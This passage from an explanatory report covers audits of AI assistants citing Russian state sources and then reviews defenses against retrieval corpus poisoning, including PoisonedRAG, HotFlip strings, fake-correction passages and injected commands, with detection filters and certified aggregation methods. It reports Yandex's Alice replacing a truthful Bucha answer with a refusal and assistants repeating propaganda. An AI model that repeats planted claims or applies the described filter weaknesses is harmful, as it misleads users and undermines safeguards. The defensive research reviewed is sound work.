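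The researchers repeated the exercise for Sweden's election. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that 20.9% of answers in Russian cited such sources, compared with at most 0.6% of answers in Swedish, English, Arabic or Somali. Arabic and Somali are also minority languages in Sweden, so asking in a minority language doesn't cause the problem by itself.

The Pravda network supplied only 44 of the 4,531 hostile citations, or 1%. The assistants cited openly Russian sources far more often, such as the foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and the online encyclopedia Ruwiki. Of 773 answers that drew on selected state media, only 42 named the outlet in the main text. But the answers were generally factual, and citing the Russian foreign ministry doesn't by itself make an answer false.

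In September, before the study was published, StratCom's director, Jānis Sārts, said that deliberate poisoning of the models was the most likely explanation, according to an interview summarized in bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026). He pointed out that a test in another country had found nothing similar. But the November study found a similar pattern in Sweden and attributes the language gap mainly to how assistants retrieve sources. It also found no rise in hostile citations before the Latvian election. This is evidence against a late burst of publishing, but a campaign that had finished months earlier would also show no rise.

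Slanted answers may also come from an assistant's operator. Centrum.cz describes a test by Ihor Samokhodskyi, who asked six assistants seven questions about known Russian disinformation. Alice, made by the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86%) and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English. When asked about the Bucha massacre, it generated a truthful answer, then replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it. That looks like a rule set by the operator, which wouldn't require any planted documents.

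### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Products and sample | Choice of questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Four consumer chatbots, 416 answers | 10 narrow prompts and 3 broad ones | 5% supported the claim, 8% linked to Pravda sites |
| ISD (Maristany de las Casas), October 2025 | Four chatbots, 300 answers | Neutral, biased and malicious questions on the war | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
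| Demos, July 2026 | Five models, 3,000 answers | 50 narratives from one sanctioned source | 16.6% could serve propaganda, 52% rebutted it |
| GDI, October 2026 | Two models, 128 answers each | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71% repeated the claim, 20–34% as true |
| StratCom (Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues), November 2026 | Four assistants, 18,263 answers | Election questions in three languages | 34.6%, 9.8% and 4.0% cited hostile-state sources |

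The last column mixes endorsements, mentions and citations, so its rows don't form a trend. Counting only claims presented as true cuts GDI's headline rate by half or more. Citation counts can also miss sources. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways during GDI's test, and one of them produced no citations, so the researchers had to read the text of each answer to identify its sources.

Leading questions also make assistants use state-linked sources more often. In the ISD audit, state-attributed sources appeared in answers to 11% of neutral questions, 18% of biased questions, and 24% of malicious ones, which demanded material to support a fixed opinion. In StratCom's data, 80% of answers cited a hostile-state source when the question asked about discrimination against Latvia's Russian speakers, compared with 56.7% when it asked neutrally about minority-language rights. Some users ask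 loaded questions, but an audit with equal numbers of each type doesn't show what a typical user sees.

In response to the Demos research, OpenAI and Mistral pointed to differences between the models offered to developers and the products the public uses. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model the researchers had used, GPT-4.1 Mini, is now retired and was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished its raw model, which leaves prompts and settings to the developer, from its Vibe Work product, which has built-in reasoning and context scanning. xAI and Google had not replied when the article appeared.

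OpenAI's objection is fair for ChatGPT, and running the same prompts there would settle it. The result is still relevant because other companies build their own assistants on developer models.

A person familiar with Anthropic said that the company has a team that detects foreign influence operations, and that it designed Claude to present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. This helps on open political questions, but it could backfire on the claim about dead soldiers, because listing r-FBI's version as one perspective among several gives it the standing that Demos objected to.

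The assistants' rankings differ between audits. Gemini cited the fewest Russian state sources in the ISD audit and did best of five chatbots in a four-question test described in Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025). But when StratCom asked questions in Russian about Latvia, hostile-state sources appeared in 57.5% of Gemini's answers, the highest share among four assistants, compared with 41.4% for Claude, 20% for Google AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI Search. The audits used different questions and languages, and the products had changed between them.

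### An estimate of half a million answers a month

None of these percentages says how many people see such answers. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* gives an estimate for the EU of at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine per month. Nobody observed these answers. The figure is a product of five numbers, added up over the member states c:

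answers per month = Σ P_c × n_c × u_c × r × 0.18

P_c is a country's population and n_c is the share of people who use chatbots for news, taken from a Reuters survey. Multiplying them gives the number of news visits, assuming each of these people makes one visit a month. The factor u_c is the share of news interest that concerns Ukraine, estimated from Google search data, and r is the average number of prompts per chatbot visit. The 18% comes from the ISD audit.

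The project calls its estimate a conservative baseline because some of these assumptions lower it. People who get news from chatbots probably do so more than once a month, and the project leaves out searches such as "Trump" that may also concern the war.

The last factor, 18%, instead makes the estimate too high, because two-thirds of ISD's questions were biased or malicious. The estimate of 504,060 is 18% of about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month. Using ISD's 11% rate for neutral questions lowers it to about 308,000. ISD also counted citations of any source attributed to the Russian state, including openly state-run media, so "influenced" is too strong a word for many of these answers.

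The project introduces its estimate with the Pravda network, but only two links in ISD's audit led to that network. Two answers in 300 would mean fewer than 19,000 such answers a month, and a rate based on two links is very uncertain. The calculation gives a rough idea of the scale of state-linked citations, but very little idea of how many people receive answers shaped by grooming.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

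A Kremlin claim could get into an assistant's answer in three ways. Someone may have planted the claim in the training data, so that the model learned it. Someone may have published pages written to turn up in the assistant's searches. Or the assistant may simply have searched a subject with little reliable material and used what it found.

| Test | If the training data was groomed | If the search results were seeded | If reliable coverage is thin |
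|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search | The claim persists | The claim disappears | The claim disappears |
| Ask about a claim newer than the training data | The model can't have learned it | The claim can appear | The claim can appear |
| Block the suspected sites | Little change | The claim becomes rarer | Little change if other sites carry it |
| Publish a reliable article on the subject | Little change without search | The answer may improve | The answer improves |
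| Watch what happens after a burst of new pages | No change until a new model is trained | A quick rise | No link to the burst |

The audits offer little evidence that training data has been groomed. Showing it would require asking the same models with search switched off, and most of the evidence consists of links that the assistants retrieved. Centrum.cz cites the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, but that experiment did not plant a political claim. Claims about recent events are too new to have come from training data. For example, Russian state media reported the capture of Volnoye on July 19, and Mistral was repeating the report as of August 2026.

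Separating the effects of seeding from those of thin coverage is harder, because seeding works best where coverage is thin. It requires knowing what the assistant would have answered if the campaign had never published anything. GDI came closest to testing this by blocking 191 sites for Claude. The blocked sites had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with the block in place they appeared for one. Yet 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that claims can reach the model by other routes, such as sites not on the list.

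StratCom's results fit neither explanation neatly. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a general shortage of information can't be the cause. But a subject may be well covered in Latvian and English while most of the Russian-language sources on it are Russian state media. That would be a data void within one language, and researchers could test for it by asking in Russian while making the assistant search in all three languages. If the hostile citations fell sharply, the choice of search language would be responsible, whatever Moscow intended when it built its Russian-language media.

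Auditors can't establish intent from a chatbot's answers alone. They also need evidence about who built a site and why. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes the clearest recent case, a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a US foreign-policy think tank, found that an advertising firm had built the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The payments and the pace of publishing make deliberate seeding very likely, but they don't show that any chatbot changed its answers.

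The most useful records are the developers' logs, which could show which pages an assistant retrieved, which of them it used, and how often people ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues ask companies to publish aggregated data on real use and to give auditors better access.

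## Detection filters and the results their authors report

A detection filter checks retrieved passages, or the answer written from them, for signs of poisoning. Most filters sit between the retriever and the language model and change neither. Different filters measure a passage's wording, its resemblance to other retrieved passages, how the retriever responds when part of the passage is removed, or activity inside a language model. The filters' own authors reported most of the figures here, and some results were much worse in the independent retests covered later.

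### Improbable wording

The simplest check uses perplexity. For a passage of n words, a language model estimates the probability p of each word given the words before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

If every word has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. The filter removes passages that score above a threshold.

Filtering by perplexity works on gibberish. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured an average perplexity of 143 for honest documents from Natural Questions. Documents with HotFlip strings scored 989 when the strings targeted Contriever and 5,726 when they targeted ANCE. But documents that contained a copy of the question scored 119, and documents that a language model had rewritten to rank highly scored 74. A threshold low enough to catch these would also remove the average honest document.

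In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a perplexity filter against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. The filter removed 59% of the planted passages and 70% of the clean ones, which is worse than removing passages at random.

*TRIS* also reports tests of two other simple defenses. The first rewords the question before the search, which is meant to break its match with a planted copy. Under attack, the system answered 18% to 29% of questions correctly with this defense and none without a defense. *TRIS* attributes the small gain to dense retrievers, which give a question and its paraphrase similar embeddings. The second defense removes duplicates by deleting texts with the same hash, a short code calculated from the exact characters. It raised accuracy to only 13% to 21%, because changing a single word changes the hash.

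The RAGuard filter retrieves 15 passages instead of five to dilute the planted ones. It splits each passage in half and compares the perplexity of the halves, since a strange string followed by a fluent claim gives a large difference. RAGuard removes a passage if the difference is in the top or bottom 2.5%, if the higher of the two perplexities is in the top 2.5%, or if the passage's similarity to the question is in the top 2.5%. The thresholds come from 1,000 passages drawn at random from the corpus. The model receives the five highest-ranked passages that remain.

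RAGuard caught 96.2% of planted passages in a test against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions and wrongly removed 2.8% of legitimate ones. The system answered 99.9% of questions correctly. RAGuard also caught 95% of planted passages rewritten by GPT-4 and 98% of those rewritten by people, but neither group was rewritten to lower the three scores.

There are reasons to doubt these results:

- As described, the similarity test would remove almost everything. In a corpus of 2.7 million passages, the top 2.5% is about 67,000 passages, and the 15 that the retriever returns should all be among them. The experiments must have set this threshold differently.
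- The reported accuracy without an attack is 100%, whereas *TRIS* measured 76% with a model from the same GPT-3.5 family and questions from the same dataset. RAGuard's accuracy measure is probably looser.
- A theorem in the paper guarantees high accuracy, but it assumes that planted passages are as rare among the retrieved passages as in the whole corpus. Corpus poisoning works by making them far more common there.

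### Clusters among the retrieved passages

PoisonedRAG plants several passages that make the same claim about the same question, so their embeddings lie close together. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this in the first stage of its filter, which divides the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means and picks out the suspiciously tight one. Before discarding that group, the filter checks how much wording its passages share, so that it doesn't throw out legitimate passages grouped with a single planted one.

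In the second stage, the answering model first writes down what it learned in training about the question. It then compares this with the remaining passages, groups the claims that agree, drops those that conflict, and chooses the more reliable source for its answer.

With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, attack success rates were:

| Planted passages among the five | No defense | First stage | Both stages |
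|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

The first stage does little against a single planted passage because it has no near-copies to cluster with. The second stage makes up for this, but it depends on what the model already knows. With all five passages planted, TrustRAG still answered 83% of questions correctly, and most of those answers must have come from the model's own knowledge. Both stages together took roughly twice as long as ordinary RAG.

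### Splitting and masking

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two filters that test how much a document's rank depends on a small part of it. One of them, RAGPart, splits every document into N fragments, embeds each one, and averages the embeddings of every combination of k fragments. The system ranks the documents separately for each combination and keeps those that appear in the most rankings.

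Suppose a document has five fragments. One is a copy of the question and scores 1.0, and the others score 0.1. If fragments are averaged three at a time (k = 3), the highest average is (1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4. A legitimate document whose fragments all score 0.5 has a higher average in all ten combinations.

RAGMask retrieves more documents than the system needs and hides a few words at a time in each. If hiding a stretch of words lowers the document's similarity to the question by at least a set amount, RAGMask deletes those words. It then ranks the shortened documents again and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

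The researchers tested four attacks on four retrievers. Two attacks used HotFlip strings, one copied the question, and one used a trained language model to rewrite the document. Both defenses lowered the share of questions for which a planted document was retrieved. RAGPart lowered it slightly more, while RAGMask preserved more of the ordinary search quality. The tests measured only retrieval, since no language model wrote answers. The attacks also started from irrelevant documents, which depend on the added words for their rank. RAGMask could in principle delete the one sentence in a long honest article that answers the question, since hiding that sentence would also lower the article's score.

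### Activity inside a model

Other filters use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) records the answering model's activations in every layer at the last token of the prompt. It trains a small network to place activations from poisoned answers close together and away from those of correct answers. It then gives each new answer the label of the nearest of 100 labeled examples.

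RevPRAG flagged 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones in tests on three question sets and five models, the largest of which was Llama 2 13B. The detection rate stayed high even when only one of five passages was planted. But the tests compared successful attacks with correct answers, so they don't show whether RevPRAG would also flag mistakes that no attack caused. RevPRAG needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a commercial model through an API can't run it. It also flags poisoned answers without correcting them.

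Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, avoid both problems by using the reranker instead, which the operator can run itself. Their filter, CEG-RAG, uses the reranker's activations to detect whether the retrieved set is poisoned and which chunks are responsible, then replaces those chunks before the model answers. It detected over 85% of poisoned sets and reduced the attack success rate by 88.74% on average.

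### Several filters in series

*TRIS* combines three checks on the 50 highest-ranked passages. The first embeds them again with a different model, divides them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second removes a passage if its first 20 tokens mostly repeat the question. The optional third check has a language model answer the question from memory and removes passages that strongly contradict that answer, unless they contain evidence of a genuine update.

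With GPT-3.5 under the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, the first two checks lowered attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Accuracy under attack rose from 33% to 74%, from 13% to 58% and from 32% to 76% on the same datasets, in that order.

Most of this reduction comes from the check for a copied question, which alone lowered attack success on Natural Questions to 4%. When the attacker reworded the copied question, that check removed almost nothing, and the attack succeeded on 32% of questions. Adding the third check lowered attack success to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

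The first check needs many unpoisoned passages. When the system retrieved only five passages in total, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. The paper attributes this to unreliable clustering of so few passages, but a rule that keeps the largest cluster would also tend to keep planted passages when they are the majority.

### The main results side by side

| Tool | What it measures | Test | Result | Cost to honest material |
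|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, as tested by Cheng and colleagues | Improbable wording | PoisonedRAG, GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Accuracy 0% → 66% | Removes 70% of honest passages |
| RAGuard | Perplexity of each half, similarity to the question | The same | Accuracy 0% → 99.9% | Removes 2.8% of honest passages |
| TrustRAG, both stages | Clusters, then conflict with the model's knowledge | Three of five passages planted, Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | Attack success 97% → 1%, accuracy 3% → 84% | First stage alone lowers accuracy without an attack from 71% to 65% |
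| *TRIS*, first two checks | Clusters, copied question | PoisonedRAG, GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Attack success 67% → 3%, accuracy 33% → 74% | Removes about a third of honest passages |
| RevPRAG | Activations of the answering model | PoisonedRAG, five models, Natural Questions | Flags 98–99% of poisoned answers | Flags 0.6–1.9% of correct answers |
| CEG-RAG | Activations of the reranker | Three question sets | Attack success cut by 88.74% on average | False-positive rate described as very low |

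The figure of about a third for *TRIS* comes from its test with reworded questions. On Natural Questions, the first two checks removed about 17 of the 50 passages per question. Only about 2.5 of those were among the five planted passages, so the checks also removed roughly 14.6 of the 45 honest ones.

### What false positives cost

Suppose a filter wrongly removes 10% of honest passages, and the system retrieves ten honest passages for each question. If the errors are independent, the chance that the filter keeps all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it removes at least one in about 65% of questions.

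RAGuard's false-positive rate on Natural Questions without an attack was 4.3%. At that rate, it would wrongly remove at least one of 15 passages in about 48% of questions, by the same calculation.

Losing a passage matters most when few others contain the answer. A filter that wrongly removes 10% of useful passages will remove the only useful passage for 10% of questions that have just one, but all three for only 0.1% of questions that have three. Filtering therefore does the most harm on obscure subjects, where planted text also has the least competition.

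Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because passages on one subject share vocabulary and style. In the extreme case, a filter with the same false-positive rate would remove all ten passages for 10% of questions and none for the rest, doing very different damage from a filter whose errors are independent.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its passage

Some tools start from an answer that someone suspects is false. RAGForensics prompts a language model to search the corpus for the passages responsible, so that the operator can remove them. Someone must first notice the false answer, and by then some users have already received it.

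Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, moved the tracing to before the answer. Their tool, TRACE, doesn't need to know the false answer. For each token in a retrieved passage, it calculates

influence(xᵢ) = ‖ ∇ log P(y | x) ‖, with the gradient taken with respect to xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the token's embedding, and y is the fixed phrase "Yes, the answer is:". A high value means that a small change to the token would strongly affect how likely the model is to begin an answer. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and keeps phrases that recur across passages. It then repeats the calculation with each of those phrases as y. If the same influential tokens recur in several passages, it raises an alarm. The recurring words often include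 the attacker's target answer.

In a balanced setting, TRACE flagged 88% of poisoned questions and 13% of clean ones, averaged over three models and three question sets. At a more sensitive setting, it detected at least as many attacks as RAGForensics in every test and took less time, but that comparison doesn't include false alarm rates.

Chen and colleagues warn that false alarms will outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. If one question in 1,000 is poisoned, then out of 100,000 questions TRACE would flag 88 of the 100 poisoned ones and wrongly flag about 13,000 of the rest, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. They therefore recommend TRACE as a first screen before a closer check.

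TRACE also detects agreement among passages, whether or not the claim they share is false. For 17 questions on which at least three honest passages supported the correct answer, it raised a false alarm 39% of the time. Having several honest passages helps protect a question from plain false claims, but it makes TRACE less reliable.

### Fluent falsehoods

These tools all rely on planted text differing measurably from honest text. The differences they measure are mostly side effects of particular attacks. HotFlip leaves gibberish, black-box PoisonedRAG leaves a copy of the question, and planting five passages for one answer leaves a cluster. A single fluent passage that answers the question without copying it has none of these traits. Avoiding them may reduce an attack's success only slightly, since PoisonedRAG's false claims often succeeded even without the copied question.

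Pathmanathan and colleagues concede that their defenses can't stop a document stating that "The capital of France is Berlin". They argue that no defense at the retrieval stage could, because retrievers measure relevance rather than truth. A model could still reject the claim using what it learned in training, as in the second stage of TrustRAG, but it can't do this for facts it never learned. *TRIS* tested its third check on ten questions about events after the model's training, and the check abstained on all ten. The first two checks still removed every planted passage for these questions, but those passages had the usual PoisonedRAG form.

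Fake corrections are probably the hardest case for these filters. The third check in *TRIS* keeps passages that show evidence of a genuine update, and CorruptRAG's planted text imitates that evidence. A stricter check would also remove real updates.

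## Aggregation methods with proofs of robustness

Aggregation methods assume that some planted passages will get past every filter, so they limit how much any one passage can change the answer. Several come with a proof that holds whatever the planted text contains, so an attacker can't break the guarantee just by writing better passages. The guarantees differ, but all of them assume that planted passages are a minority.

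### One answer per passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach with a method called RobustRAG. Ordinary RAG puts all k passages into one prompt, so an attacker can use a planted passage to tell the model that the others are out of date. RobustRAG divides the passages into groups, by default one passage each. The model answers from each group alone or replies "I don't know", so a planted passage can affect only its own group's reply.

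The system must then combine the replies. A simple vote works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, because it would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. Xiang and colleagues propose two methods for combining free-text replies.

Keyword aggregation extracts the keywords from each reply and counts how many replies contain each one. If n replies gave an answer, the system keeps the keywords whose count reaches the threshold

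μ = min(α × n, β)

where the operator sets α and β. The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Secure decoding combines the replies while the model is writing them. For each passage separately, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across passages. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a margin η, the system writes the token with the highest total. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would choose without any passages. This keeps more detail in long answers but requires access to the model's probabilities.

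### What the proof guarantees

Certified robustness is a property of one question and one number of planted passages, k′. Let M(r, a) be 1 if the reply r matches the correct answer a and 0 if not. The certified score is the worst case:

τ = min M(r, a), over every reply r that the system could give after an attacker inserts k′ passages with any text at any rank

Certified accuracy is the share of test questions with τ = 1. Even an attacker who knows the method, the model and the question can't use k′ passages to make the system answer those questions wrongly.

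There are infinitely many possible planted texts, but their effects on the keyword counts are limited. Planted passages push out the lowest-ranked honest ones, so the top k − k′ honest passages remain and their replies don't change. Each planted passage can add at most 1 to any keyword's count, however often it repeats the word. Keywords with a count of at least μ from honest replies are therefore always kept, and those with a count below μ − k′ never are. The attacker can influence only whether the keywords in between are kept. The certification program runs the model on every combination of these keywords and records the worst result. It repeats this for each number of planted passages that might produce an answer, because that number affects μ. If more than 15 keywords are in between, it treats the question as uncertified.

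The proof for secure decoding is similar. A probability is at most 1, so k′ planted passages can change the gap between two tokens by at most k′. If the gap among the other passages is larger than η + k′, the decoder always picks their leading token.

Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about who runs OpenAI. Every genuine passage leads to the reply "Altman", and every planted one to "Cook". With α = 0.4 and β = 4, a keyword needs four votes.

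| Planted passages | Votes for Altman | Votes for Cook | Keywords kept | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | Altman | Holds |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | Altman | Holds |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | Altman, Cook | None |

Changing the threshold can't restore the guarantee in the last row. The threshold has to be higher than the number of planted passages but no higher than the number of honest votes for Altman, which is possible with four planted passages but not with five. This agrees with the experiments, where certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted.

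This example favors the defense because every honest passage answers the question. If only three did and the rest led to "I don't know", three planted passages would be enough to end the guarantee. With the default settings that Xiang and colleagues used for short answers (α = 0.2 and β = 3), a keyword never needs more than two votes among ten passages, so two planted passages can get "Cook" into the final prompt.

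### Certified and measured accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each question set, with ten passages from Google Search and one planted passage. The results are for Llama 2 7B. RealtimeQA contains questions about recent news.

| Question set and method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PoisonedRAG | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, ordinary RAG | 61% | None | 9% | 76% |
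| RealtimeQA, keywords | 64% | 34% | 64% | 11% |
| RealtimeQA, secure decoding | 61% | 31% | 60% | 3% |
| Natural Questions, ordinary RAG | 57% | None | 33% | 38% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 56% | 31% | 55% | 9% |
| Natural Questions, secure decoding | 53% | 36% | 51% | 5% |

Certified accuracy is a lower limit that holds for any planted passage, while accuracy under PoisonedRAG measures the defense against one attack that wasn't designed to beat it. A stronger attack could lower accuracy towards the certified figure but not below it. Both figures apply only to the test set. The certification program requires the correct answer and the honest passages, so an operator can't use it to check a live answer.

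Certified accuracy was much lower than ordinary accuracy, probably because many questions have few passages that state the answer. On multiple-choice questions, where votes are easy to count, certified accuracy was 69% to 71%.

RobustRAG usually lost little accuracy on clean questions with short answers. The loss was larger for biographies, where the Llama 2 score fell from 71.8 out of 100 to 62.2 with keyword aggregation and to 70.6 with the secure decoding setting that favors quality. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Putting more passages in each group recovers some accuracy but leaves fewer votes, so one planted passage spoils a larger share of them.

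### The largest set of passages that agree

In RobustRAG's keyword version, the model replies to each passage separately, then writes the final answer from a few keywords taken from those replies. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate replies only to choose passages, then gives the model the chosen passages in full.

A small classifier judges whether each pair of replies contradicts each other. The system then draws a graph in which each passage is a point and a line joins any two passages whose replies conflict. It looks for the largest set of points with no lines between them, known as a maximum independent set. Search rank is used only to break ties between sets of equal size, so four low-ranked passages that agree are chosen over three high-ranked ones.

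The proof is short if the classifier never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the passages are planted. The honest passages agree with one another, so they form a set of k − k′ passages. Any set that includes a planted passage can't include an honest one, so it has at most k′ passages and is too small to be chosen.

The theorem for a classifier that makes mistakes is more restrictive. It assumes that at most one-fifth of the passages are planted, that mistakes on different pairs are independent, and that the classifier wrongly reports a contradiction between honest replies less than 0.5/m of the time, where m is the number of honest passages. Under these conditions, the probability that a planted passage gets through shrinks quickly as k grows. But the error limit falls from 6.25% for eight honest passages to 1.25% for 40, so the classifier has to become more accurate as the system retrieves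 more. Independence is also doubtful under attack, because wording that fools the classifier about one honest reply may fool it about all of them.

Shen and colleagues simulated small cases with error rates of 5% on honest pairs and 20% or 40% on mixed pairs. The chance of choosing a planted passage stayed near zero up to about three planted passages out of ten, or seven out of 20.

The main tests of ReliabilityRAG used prompt injection. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, its accuracy without an attack was 66.0%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary RAG and 60.4% for RobustRAG. With an injected command in the top-ranked passage, accuracy fell to 59.6% for ReliabilityRAG, 31.2% for ordinary RAG and 57.6% for RobustRAG. The improvement over RobustRAG was greatest on biographies, where ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 without an attack and RobustRAG scored 61.2.

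Checking every set of passages takes too long when there are many, so for 50 passages the system draws 20 random pairs, answers from each pair, and compares the answers. This version does weight passages by rank, giving each passage 0.9 times the weight of the one above it.

### Web results that change over time

A majority vote can be wrong when the facts have just changed, because many older pages can outnumber one accurate report of, say, a new chief executive. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) addresses this with a method that stores its previous answer.

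Each passage i gets a label yᵢ, which is 1 if the system keeps it and 0 if it drops it. The system chooses the labels that minimize

E(y) = Σ [ yᵢ × Fᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) × Sᵢ ] + Σ Mᵢⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Sᵢ is high if the passage's reply agrees with many others and the passage ranks well. Fᵢ is high if the reply contradicts widely supported replies. Mᵢⱼ measures how far two replies agree, so the last sum penalizes keeping one and dropping the other. Choosing which to keep is equivalent to a minimum-cut problem, splitting a network in two by cutting the connections with the smallest total weight, which computers can solve exactly and quickly.

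If two passages say Altman, one says Cook, and the classifier scores them perfectly, the Cook passage has S = 0 and F = 1, so the system drops it. If two say Cook and one says Altman, the system drops the Altman passage, which is true, for the same reason. Solving the minimization problem exactly therefore doesn't prove that the kept passages are honest, and the theory doesn't certify that the system can withstand any given number of planted passages.

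For later searches, the previous answer joins the network as an extra passage. Its support is

S_old = π × L / (π × L + (1 − π) × (1 − L))

where π is how strongly the earlier passages supported it and L is how strongly the new ones do. If π is 0.8 and L is 0.3, S_old is 0.63, so a single batch of unfavorable pages doesn't erase the old answer. The same feature could preserve a falsehood, because once an attack succeeds, the false answer has a vote in the next round.

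Chen and colleagues tested 500 questions whose answers change, with 50 web pages per question and DeepSeek as the model. When the top-ranked page was planted, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 25.7% | 53.2% |
| RobustRAG | 45.0% | 34.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 53.9% | 27.5% |
| RADAR | 63.6% | 17.5% |

These figures favor RADAR somewhat, because the other methods had to process a growing set of old pages, which they weren't designed to do. On RealtimeQA, each question was asked once with ten passages, the top one planted. RADAR and ReliabilityRAG both reached 70% accuracy there, with attack success rates of 11% and 14%, respectively.

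### Proofs about embeddings

PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel look for agreement among vectors, so they don't need a separate reply for each passage. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It represents each set by joining its three embeddings end to end. It then chooses the set whose joined vector needs the smallest radius to cover more than half of the others, and gives the model the average of that set's three embeddings.

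The proof limits how far planted passages can shift this result in the embedding space. It does not guarantee a correct answer. It requires more than half of the sets to contain no planted passage:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K, and ε is the number planted. With one planted passage among eight, 35 of the 56 possible sets of three are clean, and the condition holds. With two, only 20 are clean, and it fails. The tests used a poisoning rate of 20%, or 1.6 passages out of eight, so the guarantee doesn't cover any test that rounded this up to two.

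The limit is also loose. It averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, for Mistral 7B under the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, which leaves room for a large change in meaning.

The measured results are better than the proof suggests. Across four attacks and three question sets with GPT-5 mini, the attack success rate was 0% to 9% and accuracy was 41% to 59%. Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy with 1% attack success in the abstract but 68% accuracy in the results section.

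*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, by default the public encoder BGE-M3, to measure how each passage changes that model's internal representation of the question. It subtracts the average change from each passage's change to get a residual, then finds the geometric median of the residuals, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme values hardly move a median. For example, the median of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 100 is 1, while the mean is 20.8. *RAGSentinel* keeps up to half of the passages, choosing those whose residuals are closest to the median and to their neighbors.

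The theorem guarantees that no kept passage is planted if three assumptions hold: fewer than half of the passages are planted, the honest residuals cluster together, and every planted residual lies at least a certain distance from every honest one. The last assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that a false passage needn't be separated in this way, and an operator can't check the condition without knowing which passages are planted.

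The conditions are also stricter than they look. Because the method subtracts the average, the residuals add up to zero. With one planted passage among ten, the average honest residual is therefore one-ninth as long as the planted one. The theorem requires this average to be longer than 1.25 times the largest distance between two honest residuals, so the planted residual must be more than 11 times as long as that distance. In this case, the proof covers only planted passages that stand out very clearly.

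In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one PoisonedRAG passage among ten succeeded 3% to 11% of the time with the defense and 32% to 61% without it. The defense also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy when no passages were poisoned, from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO. With four or more planted passages, false answers outnumbered correct ones. Quan and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew the method but couldn't query the second model, and their attacks raised the success rate by only a few points. A real attacker, however, could download BGE-M3 and test passages against it.

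| Method | What the proof guarantees | Planted passages covered |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | A correct answer, for each certified question | Up to 4 of 10 at best, 1 of 10 at the default settings for short answers |
| ReliabilityRAG | No planted passage chosen, with high probability when k is large | At most one-fifth |
| PRA-RAG | A limited shift in the combined embedding | 1 of 8 |
| RAGSentinel | No planted passage chosen | Fewer than half, if they stand out clearly enough |
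| RADAR | An exact solution to its own selection problem | No certified number |

### Limiting influence without a proof

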